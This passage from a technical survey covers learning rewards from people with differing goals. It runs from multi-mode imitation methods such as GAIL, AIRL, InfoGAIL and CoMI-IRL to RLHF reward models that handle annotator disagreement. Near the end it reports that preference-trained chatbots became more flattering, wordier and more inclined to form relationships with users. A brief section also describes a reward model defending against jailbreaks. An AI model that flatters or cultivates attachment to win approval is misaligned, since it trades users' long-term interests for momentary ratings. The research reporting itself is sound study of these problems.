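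The method chooses as its next question the list of trajectories whose ranking is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Such a list contains trajectories that are likely to be ranked differently under different goals but that a person can rank with some confidence. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the method plans only one question ahead. Myers and colleagues note that this shortcut can be far from the best in unfavourable cases.

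The simulations used 1,000 recorded attempts at Lunar Lander and 351 ways for a Fetch robot to put a banana on a shelf. In each run, two simulated people with randomly chosen rewards ranked six of these at a time. The two-reward model's error fell over 15 rankings. A single-reward model's error stayed about the same in the typical run, but its average across runs rose because of runs in which the two people wanted very different things.

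Choosing questions actively also reduced the data required. The method needed about 35% fewer rankings in Lunar Lander, and about 25% fewer on the robot task, to predict answers as well as random questioning did. In Lunar Lander, policies trained on the rewards it learned also scored higher under the simulated people's true rewards. On the robot task, however, the error in the reward weights was not significantly lower than with random questioning.

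A further simulation used five goals, still with lists of six items. The method predicted rankings much better than the alternatives, although lists of six guarantee only that two goals can be identified. Its predictions were not significantly worse when the researchers set the number of goals to three or seven instead of the correct five, but a model with one goal did significantly worse. This is reassuring for someone who wants predictions and does not know the number of goals. However, Myers and colleagues also propose finding that number by trying several values, and this result suggests that predictive accuracy may not identify the right one.

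They then ran two online studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked Lunar Lander attempts. Before each ranking, the participant received a random instruction to prefer either soft landings on the pad or staying in the air as long as possible. One instruction had a 60% chance of appearing and the other 40%. The algorithm was not given the instruction. In the second, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked videos of the robot according to their own preferences about the shelves. One member of each pair answered 60% of the questions and the other 40%, and the algorithm was not given the identity of the person answering.

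In both studies, the algorithm learned from 15 rankings and then predicted ten others. It learned significantly faster from active questions than from random ones, needing around 35% less data in Lunar Lander and around 10% less on the robot task.

Myers and colleagues also tested whether two rewards were better than one by comparing models fitted to the answers to the random questions. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the held-out rankings. The last row is the score for treating all 720 possible orders of six items as equally likely.

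| Model | Lunar Lander | Banana on a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two rewards | −5.91 | −4.70 |
| All orders equally likely | −6.58 | −6.58 |

The advantage of two rewards was highly significant in Lunar Lander, but on the robot task it could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). With 13 pairs of participants, the robot study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The comparison also favors the two-reward model because the single-reward baseline was weak. The baseline added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and ignored the rest of the ranking. In Lunar Lander it predicted worse than random guessing, so beating it is weak evidence that the two-reward model would beat a carefully fitted single reward. The two-reward model itself did only modestly better than random guessing there, assigning the actual rankings about twice the probability.

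The Lunar Lander study could have tested goal recovery directly, because the researchers knew which instruction each ranking was based on, but they measured only how well the models predicted new rankings. Participants in the robot study had their own preferences, which makes it closer to real disagreement but leaves no known rewards to compare with the inferred ones.

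## How do generative models learn a reward for each kind of behaviour?

Many of the methods in the previous section solve a planning problem every time they adjust a reward, which is very slow for a robot with several joints and a continuous range of movements. Mone and colleagues estimated that a Bayesian method of this kind would need about 50 hours for each round of sampling on 30,000 recorded steps. A faster version without planning scored at or near zero at telling the modes apart in all five of their simulated robot tasks.

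Generative methods avoid repeated planning. They train one neural network to produce behaviour while a second learns to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations.

### A generator and a discriminator

Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. The generator is a policy π that acts in a simulator. The discriminator D is a classifier that takes one state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrations. Training alternates between improving D and using reinforcement learning to make the policy's actions harder to tell from the demonstrator's:

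min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

E_demo and E_π are averages over the demonstrations and over the policy's own behaviour, H is entropy, and λ is a weight.

Suppose half of the drivers in the earlier example pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right, but the policy currently goes left 80% of the time. The best possible discriminator gives a left pass a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, of coming from a demonstrator, and a right pass 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71. Going right earns more reward, so the policy shifts that way. When it goes each way 50% of the time, both probabilities are 0.5 and the policy needs no further correction.

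The discriminator therefore guides training but does not end up representing the goal. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a perfectly trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Every policy is optimal under such a constant reward.

### Getting a reward out of the discriminator

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, builds a reward f into the discriminator:

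D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Maximising this reward amounts to optimising the maximum-entropy objective with f as the reward. At the end of training D is again 0.5 everywhere, which here means that f(s,a) equals the log of the demonstrator's action probability. This is the log-policy reward from the first section, which made the walker seem nearly indifferent to the library.

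To get closer to the real goal, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

They prove that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They also assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator and perfect training.

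The walker's outing doesn't meet the third condition. The street and the bakery are linked because the junction leads directly to both, and the library and home are linked because the street leads directly to both, but nothing links one pair to the other. The shaped reward of 2.7 for the street, 0 for the library and −3 for home therefore still fits, although it depends only on where the walker is. If the walker could also wait in any place for a step, all the states would be linked. Someone who earned 2.7 for every step spent in the street would mostly stay there, so seeing the walker move on to the library would rule that reward out.

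In random decision problems with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when Fu and colleagues let g depend only on the state. When they let g depend on the action too, AIRL recovered a shaped reward. After the transitions changed, a policy trained on that shaped reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

The simulated ant from the first section, which lost the use of two legs, scored 130 with the reward learned by AIRL, compared with 316 with the true reward and −59 with a policy copied by GAIL. On the intact ant, GAIL did slightly better than AIRL (1,359 against 1,239), so having a learned reward helped only when the body changed. Making the reward depend only on the state reduced AIRL's imitation score from 1,840 to 892 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

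### Why some kinds of behaviour disappear

GAIL and AIRL both treat all the demonstrations as the work of one demonstrator. A single policy could in principle still go left of the obstacle half of the time, but training often loses one of the modes.

Suppose the policy always passes on the left. The discriminator then gives a pass on the left a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, of coming from a demonstrator, and a pass on the right a probability close to 1. Passing on the right would earn a much higher reward, but the policy never does it and so never receives that reward.

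Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) observed this kind of collapse repeatedly in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*. With plain adversarial imitation, an arm trained on demonstrations of reaching for two targets reached for only one. A two-legged robot trained on demonstrations of running forwards, running backwards and jumping only jumped, and a simulated humanoid trained on demonstrations of balancing and of running in two directions only balanced.

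Modes can also blend, because the discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time. A policy can match most of these pairs without producing a whole trajectory that resembles a demonstration. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) trained GAIL on the driving of a person who sometimes overtook on the left and sometimes on the right in a racing simulator. GAIL overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left after passing the other car.

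### Tying behaviour to a latent code

InfoGAIL gives the policy an additional input, a latent code c that selects which kind of behaviour to produce, so the policy becomes π(a|s,c). The algorithm draws a code at random before each simulated drive and keeps it fixed until the drive ends.

A network can simply ignore an extra input, so Li and colleagues reward it for making the code recognisable. Their measure is the mutual information between the code and the behaviour τ, which is how much seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the code. Calculating this exactly is too hard, so they train another classifier, Q, to guess the code from the behaviour, and use a lower limit:

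L_I = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c;τ)

The full objective adds this term to GAIL's:

min over π and Q, max over D: E_demo[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L_I − λ₂H(π)

Suppose there are two equally likely codes, so H(c) is ln 2, or 0.69. If the policy always passes on the left under both codes, Q predicts the code no better than chance, and L_I is 0. If the policy passes on the left 80% of the time under one code and on the right 80% of the time under the other, L_I rises to 0.19. If it always passes on the left under one code and always on the right under the other, Q's prediction is always correct and L_I reaches its maximum of 0.69. The L_I term encourages the policy to behave differently under the two codes, while the discriminator keeps the behaviour under each code close to something the drivers did.

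Hausman and colleagues arrived at the same objective from a different starting point. They wanted a policy that is hard to predict (high entropy) without the code but easy to predict (low entropy) with it. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information. With this term, their robot arm reached both targets, and all four in a harder version of the task. The two-legged robot learned all three movements. The humanoid also separated its three movements, although it ran backwards less well than the demonstrator.

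They also tried a continuous code, which removes the need to choose the number of modes in advance. It found both targets when there were two, but only two of them when there were four.

Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL on 80 overtaking manoeuvres, using camera images and no labels. Q assigned 81.9% of the driver's states and actions to the correct side. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, reached 55.4%, barely better than guessing, and a neural network classifier reached 90.8%.

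InfoGAIL assumes that the frequency of each mode is known. Suppose 90% of drivers pass on the left, but the two codes are equally likely. If the policy always passes on the left under the first code, it must pass on the right 20% of the time under the second to match the drivers overall. The discriminator then pushes the policy under the second code towards a mixture of both behaviours, while the information term pushes it towards passing on the right, which few drivers do.

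Both methods produce a policy for each mode but no reusable reward. Hausman and colleagues begin their derivation with a separate reward for each intention, but training leaves only a policy and two classifiers. Someone who wants to predict where the left-passing drivers would go after a change to the road therefore has only a policy that imitates their old movements.

Li and colleagues add a hand-written reward, for example for driving faster, to limit how much the policy copies the driver's mistakes. In a separate test without codes, the added reward increased the policy's average distance driven from 1,124 to 1,227, compared with 1,204 for the human driver. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of good driving, not from anything the method inferred.

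### Inferring a reward from one new demonstration

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, attach the code to the reward as well as the policy. Their method, PEMIRL, combines AIRL's discriminator with a mutual-information term. It calls the code a context variable, m, and trains three networks together: q(m|τ) infers the context from a demonstration, f(s,a,m) gives the reward in that context, and π(a|s,m) acts on it. Each round of training has four steps:

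1. Take some unlabelled demonstrations and use q to infer a context for each.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with those contexts.
3. Adjust q to recover each context from the resulting behaviour, and adjust f so that different contexts lead to behaviour that q can tell apart.
4. Update the discriminator that contains f, and then the policy, as in AIRL.

Together, these steps minimise

KL(demonstrations given m ‖ behaviour predicted by f given m) − E[log q(m|τ)]

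The first term, averaged over contexts, fits the reward to the demonstrations, and the second links the context to the behaviour. Because the contexts come from real demonstrations, common goals appear more often in training without anyone specifying their frequencies.

After training, the model can infer the context m from a single demonstration of a new task. Fixing m in f gives a reward for that task, which ordinary reinforcement learning can use to train a new policy. This is similar to how an observer in the previous section placed a new passenger in a group, but m can vary continuously, so it can represent a goal that no earlier demonstrator had.

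Yu and colleagues tested this in a maze where each task had a different goal position. They showed the program one route to a new goal, then moved the maze's barrier to the other side so the demonstrated route no longer worked. In another test, they demonstrated whether a simulated ant should walk forwards or backwards, then disabled two of its legs.

| What the program used after the change | Maze | Ant |
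|---|---|---|
| PEMIRL's policy, copied without further training | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| AIRL's single reward for all tasks | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| Discriminator from a version of InfoGAIL, used as a reward | −29.7 | −38.7 |
| PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

AIRL failed because it learned a kind of average of the rewards for different goals. The InfoGAIL discriminator failed because its output became nearly uniform, as the theory predicts. PEMIRL's own policy did no better than the other copied policies, so the improvement came from retraining on the inferred reward.

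These are good results for transfer, but the tasks differed in simple ways, such as the position of a goal or the direction of travel. All the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward, so the experiment does not test inference from mistakes. The network q can also represent a new demonstration only in terms of the variation in its training demonstrations. If every training demonstration goes directly to its goal, q may encode a habitual stop on the way as the destination.

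*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on context-based methods and learns a reward and a policy for each task. It also allows the tasks to differ in their starting states and transitions.

### Finding the clusters before the rewards

Mone and colleagues mainly compared their method with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 successor to InfoGAIL. Ess-InfoGAIL needs a fixed number of codes, K, and labels for a small share of the demonstrations, about 1% in those tests. Mone and colleagues argue that such methods use the code both to sort the demonstrations and to shape what the policy learns. If the policy fails to reproduce one kind of behaviour, the sorting also gets worse, and it is hard to tell which part went wrong.

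CoMI-IRL, their own method from the previous section, avoids this by working in three separate steps:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, turns each demonstration into a list of numbers. During training, each demonstration passes through the network twice with different parts switched off at random. Training pulls the two results together and pushes them away from the results for other demonstrations. It also keeps short segments close to the demonstration they came from.
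2. A graph connects each demonstration to its nearest neighbours. If the graph falls into separate islands, each island is a cluster. Otherwise, the algorithm looks for densely connected groups and picks the grouping that changes least when its settings change.
3. AIRL or GAIL then runs separately on each cluster.

The same kind of training can also be used for imitation alone. Discrete Style Diffusion Policy, which Kujanpää and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts short stretches of driving into styles. A diffusion model, which generates behaviour by removing noise step by step, then drives in a chosen style. Mone and colleagues describe this method as cloning behaviour without inferring a reward.

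Mone and colleagues used 100 demonstrations of each mode, all from trained programs. Two robot arms, Reacher and Pusher, each had six target positions. Three walking or running robots each had three modes: moving forwards, moving backwards and staying in place. Ess-InfoGAIL ran with K set to 3, 6 and 12, so K matched the true number of modes in only some runs. The table shows how well the inferred groups matched the intended modes, measured by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

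| Method | Reacher (6 modes) | Pusher (6) | Walker (3) | Hopper (3) | HalfCheetah (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| k-means with the correct number | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

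In every task, Ess-InfoGAIL did best with the correct number of modes, and in Hopper its score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 when K was four times too large. But the test of excess codes was harsh. The researchers created it by duplicating the labelled demonstrations, so the labels trained the algorithm to separate identical behaviour.

Pusher and Hopper were easy for any method that had the right number of modes, including k-means. The trained network made the most difference in Reacher and Walker, where demonstrations of different modes overlap more.

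### Better clusters and better rewards

A good grouping does not guarantee a good reward. Mone and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means they are equivalent. The figures for k-means and CoMI-IRL below come from the versions that used AIRL.

| Method | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
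| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| k-means with the correct number | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

CoMI-IRL learned rewards closer to the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL did in every task except Reacher, and its policies earned significantly more of the true reward in all five tasks. But distances of 0.56 and 0.61 are still large, even though the clusters in Hopper were perfect, so much of the remaining error must come from the step that infers a reward from a single kind of behaviour.

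The trained network added little to reward recovery. K-means followed by AIRL gave almost the same distances as CoMI-IRL, although its clusters were clearly worse in Walker and HalfCheetah. Most of the improvement over Ess-InfoGAIL therefore seems to come from separating clustering from reward learning and from using AIRL.

In Walker and HalfCheetah, CoMI-IRL's rewards were closer to the true ones when it used GAIL (0.58 and 0.37). This result fits the theory less well, because GAIL's discriminator should end up uninformative. Training may have stopped before the discriminator reached that point. If so, the quality of the reward would depend on when training ended.

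### Splitting one goal or merging two

Clusters of similar behaviour may not correspond to goals. In Reacher, as the previous section described, CoMI-IRL split the demonstrations for each of the six targets by elbow position. Its clustering score of 0.84 matches the score for six equal groups that are each split perfectly in half.

Methods that learn codes and behaviour together can also split one goal across several codes. Hausman and colleagues trained their arm on a single target with two codes, after thinning out the data to make such a split easier, and each code produced a different path to the target. The demonstrations had approached the target in one consistent way, so the difference came from the mutual-information term. When there are more codes than goals, this term still rewards any difference that makes the codes recognisable.

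How much harm a split does depends on how the result is used. Someone who wants to choose how a robot moves may prefer 12 clusters, because CoMI-IRL produced a separate policy for each elbow position at every target, while Ess-InfoGAIL did not offer that choice. But each of the 12 rewards misrepresents the goal by favouring one elbow position, which the true reward does not do. If a shelf blocked that position, a robot trained on the reward might reject a good route to the target that used the other one.

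Merging two goals into one cluster is harder to repair than splitting one goal across several. An analyst who knows which clusters belong together can combine their rewards, but a merged cluster has only one reward to explain both goals. Suppose two people cross a yard along paths that match at 19 of 20 steps. At the other step, one walks through a puddle and the other goes round it. An algorithm that groups similar movements could easily put both paths in one cluster.

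A method that groups by reward would give that one step much more weight. With β = 1, a person for whom the puddle is worse by 5 has a 0.7% chance of walking through it, compared with 50% for a person who does not care. Seeing someone walk through it therefore multiplies the odds that they do not care by about 75. If the paths were identical at every step, neither approach could separate the people without further evidence, such as their behaviour in another yard.

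The experiments by Mone and colleagues provide little evidence about this risk, because their modes were different targets or directions of movement, which are easy to see in the behaviour. CoMI-IRL did split the demonstrations more when new behaviour arrived later. It divided them into four or five clusters in Hopper and HalfCheetah when it learned two of the three modes first and then received the third. Mone and colleagues expect the differences between real people to be subtler, and propose comparing the clusters with the intentions that people state.

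## How do reward models for language models represent people who disagree?

To train a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, so that the preferred answers score higher, and use reinforcement learning to make a language model write answers with high scores. Like IRL, this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), infers a reward from human choices, but people judge finished answers instead of giving demonstrations.

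### Scoring answers from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(a) is the score of answer a:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training minimises the average of −log P over the recorded choices. If 80% of people prefer a to b, the best fit gives a a reward ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than b's. This is the same gap as for the walker who took one route on 80% of mornings. The formula is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and two options, and T-REX applied it to ranked attempts at a game.

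Because people judge complete answers, the observer does not have to model their planning, and so needs no discount factor or transition probabilities. One ambiguity remains, because adding the same number to the scores of both answers to a prompt does not change the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the answers to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the worse answer to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the better answer to the second.

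### What pooling does to disagreement

RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons, so each answer gets one score for the whole population. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning a comparison with another answer.

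One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose it can offer either essay tips or information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, and the two answers have the following values for the students who give feedback.

| Answer | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Share who prefer it |
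|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The reward model scores the essay tips 1.39 higher than the grant information, although the grant information is worth more on average. A chatbot trained on this reward would leave out the grants. This omission would help most students slightly but badly harm those who need the money.

A better algorithm could not correct this from the same data. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be 0.4 and the essay tips would be the better choice, but each student would still give the same answers to every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. As an earlier section showed, anonymous comparisons can even make two opposed groups look like one indifferent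 group. The two rankings agree when the hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

Borda count does not always follow the majority either. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The 60% majority prefers A to each of the others, so A has a Borda count of 0.6. But B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7 and the reward model ranks it first. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first.

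The larger group could also make A win by lying. If its members claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4, below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a chatbot have an incentive to lie like this.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the pooled reward fits a group worse the smaller and more distinctive the group is. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the distance between the pooled weights and the group's own weights is at least

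ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and D is the largest possible size of the features. They also trained pooled reward models on the choices of two simulated groups with different tastes. With equal groups, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so for the minority the model did worse than a coin toss.

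### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces each score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices under

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a has a mean 1 higher than b, people choose a 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. Another version gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed list.

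A wide distribution indicates that something outside the text affects how people judge the answer. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. They did not tell the reward model which criterion each comparison used. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explained. For the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It was only 0.53 on the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the criteria.

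They then used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32%, but for only 13% when the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic score, the bottom 1% of each distribution. Using the pessimistic score left its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness unchanged at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

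Pessimism suits disagreements in which one side's concern is safety. It penalises any answer that some people value much less than others do, and that could include the grant information. The distribution also does not identify who holds which view, so a chatbot cannot use it to give each student the answer they want.

### Inferring a code for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, assume that the developers know which comparisons came from the same person. An encoder network, q, reads several of a person's comparisons and outputs a distribution over a latent code z. The reward model takes the code as an extra input, so the score becomes r(a,z). Training maximises

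E[log P(choice | a, b, z)] − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term favours codes that help predict the person's choices. The second keeps the codes close to a common prior p(z), which discourages the encoder from giving each person an arbitrary code that would mean nothing for anyone else. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder infers a code from the answers without retraining. PEMIRL, described in the previous section, similarly infers a code from demonstrations.

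The learned rewards differed greatly in size between codes, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users, so the researchers replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others. This average, in effect the user's own Borda count, puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards the strength of their preferences, so the low-income student's 10 and the high-income student's 1 would count the same.

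In one test, simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty. Variational preference learning predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 50% for a pooled model. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all users agreed, so in the two-user test the pooled model could hardly have done better than guessing. The encoder can therefore find large, consistent differences, but ordinary feedback contains much more agreement.

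### Serving the worst-off group

Even with a correct reward for each group, someone has to decide what a shared chatbot should do. MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, trains it for whichever group is worst off. It first sorts people into a fixed number of groups with a version of expectation-maximisation that puts each person entirely in one group. It then looks for the policy π that achieves

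max over π, min over groups u: E_π[r_u] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The last term penalises moving far from the original language model, π_ref. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy to increase that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) relates this to the more common practice of maximising a weighted sum of several rewards, which gives the max–min objective when the weights are chosen to make the sum as small as possible.

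GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of the original model. In the first of three tests, the max–min chatbot won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on a pooled reward, with ten times as many people in the first group, won 55% and 45%. The max–min chatbot therefore did much better than the pooled one by the minority's standards and no worse by the majority's, which is possible when one answer can satisfy both groups.

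When the groups' wishes conflict, the result depends on how their rewards are scaled. Suppose the college chatbot gives grant information with probability p and essay tips otherwise. High-income students then receive an average reward of 1 − p, and low-income students receive 10p. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worse-off group makes these equal, at p = 1/11. The chatbot then mentions grants only 9% of the time, because low-income students gain ten times as much from grant information as high-income students gain from essay tips. If the reward models scaled both groups' rewards from 0 to 1, the same rule would mention grants half of the time, and comparisons alone are not enough to determine which scale is right.

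### Personal rewards built from shared parts

More recent methods avoid sorting people into groups. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of basic reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and give each person i their own mixture of them:

r_i(a) = w_i1 R₁(a) + w_i2 R₂(a) + …

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Training fits the basic rewards and each person's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry formula with r_i in place of a common score. For a new user, the basic rewards stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which takes few comparisons.

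Suppose a detailed answer scores 2 on R₁ and 0 on R₂, and a short answer scores 0 and 1. Someone who weights R₁ at 0.75 and R₂ at 0.25 values the answers at 1.5 and 0.25, and prefers the detailed one with probability 78%. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers it with probability 40%. Pluralistic alignment (PAL), an earlier method, also gives each person a mixture, but it mixes prototype "ideal points" and bases an answer's reward on its distance from the person's own point.

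*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a set of LoRe-style personal rewards as a jury that represents the original annotators in later decisions. Because the jury preserves the annotators' disagreement, developers can take it into account when they choose how to settle it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined what the experts, which are separate reward functions, had learned. A network called a router gives each expert k a weight π_k(x) for prompt x, and the probability of a choice is

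P(a preferred to b) = Σ π_k(x) exp(r_k(a)) / (exp(r_k(a)) + exp(r_k(b))), summing over the experts

In the usual version, the router gave all the experts nearly equal weights, and the experts scored answers in similar ways. Wang and colleagues added terms to the training objective that favour using a few experts for each prompt and all of them across prompts, and that penalise correlation between experts' scores. On questions from online forums, the share of each expert's most typical prompts from a single subject area rose from 61% to 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

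The clearer division helped when they adapted the router to new preferences. With 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the usual version. But the experts corresponded to subjects such as cooking and fiction, not to the goals of different groups of people. If two students ask the same question, a given answer gets the same reward for both until someone adapts the router.

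### Tests with real annotators

In several comparisons, personalised reward models did less well on real people's choices than in simulations. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and PRISM, a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries. They kept the comparisons that seemed most open to personal taste. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, a pooled Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted 68% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64% on PRISM, compared with 55% and 58% for variational preference learning and 57% and 54% for PAL. The pooled model had an advantage because it could also train on comparisons from people who had given too few for personalisation.

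Bose and colleagues compared the methods using the same features from an existing reward model. On PRISM, with fewer than four training examples per person on average, the pooled model predicted 62.5% of choices, variational preference learning 61.4%, PAL 64.9% and LoRe 71.0%. PAL's advantage over the pooled model came entirely from people in its training data, and it was slightly worse for new users.

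LoRe's lead was much smaller in the newest comparison, by Xu and colleagues. Their method, PerSPL, uses the same kind of personal reward as LoRe but also learns from answers that nobody has compared. During training, it pushes the average score of each compared pair towards zero, so that scores for different prompts become comparable. It can then label an isolated answer as one a particular user would probably like or dislike, discard the uncertain cases and retrain on the rest. The table gives the percentage of real people's choices that each method predicted. MRM learns a starting point from which a reward model can adapt quickly to a new person.

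| Method | Reddit summaries, known users | Reddit summaries, new users | Chatbot Arena, known users | Chatbot Arena, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.4 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 57.6 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| PAL | 57.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| LoRe | 65.2 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 70.0 | 69.6 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.9 | 70.3 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

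Variational preference learning and PAL used older, smaller language models here, so their low scores are weak evidence about the methods themselves. The other four rows all use the same features. On Chatbot Arena, the pooled model did about as well as LoRe and MRM, and PerSPL's lead of about three points was similar to the variation between runs. Personalisation helped more on the Reddit summaries, where each known user provided 150 labelled examples instead of 25.

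In the most direct test, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified language model, and another received a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained a third on everyone's pooled comparisons, and a fourth on the same comparisons with a learned code for each participant. They trained both directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

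Participants preferred both trained chatbots to the other two, but the personal codes helped only marginally. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training already personalises responses to some extent, because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions. Two years had passed since the original comparisons, so some participants' tastes may also have changed.

Training on preferences also made the chatbots more flattering, wordier and more inclined to form a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in a short conversation, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits may do harm in the long term. As with the diner at the donut shop, accurately predicting what a person chooses in the moment can be a poor guide to what they want overall.

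The team also had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but it matched participants' individual judgements far less well than participants matched their own when they repeated them. This weakens the evidence for methods tested only on simulated annotators. People also find it hard to judge how well an answer suits someone else. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found only moderate agreement among trained annotators on this task, and the scores of trained reward models correlated with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.3.

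### Reward models that write a verdict

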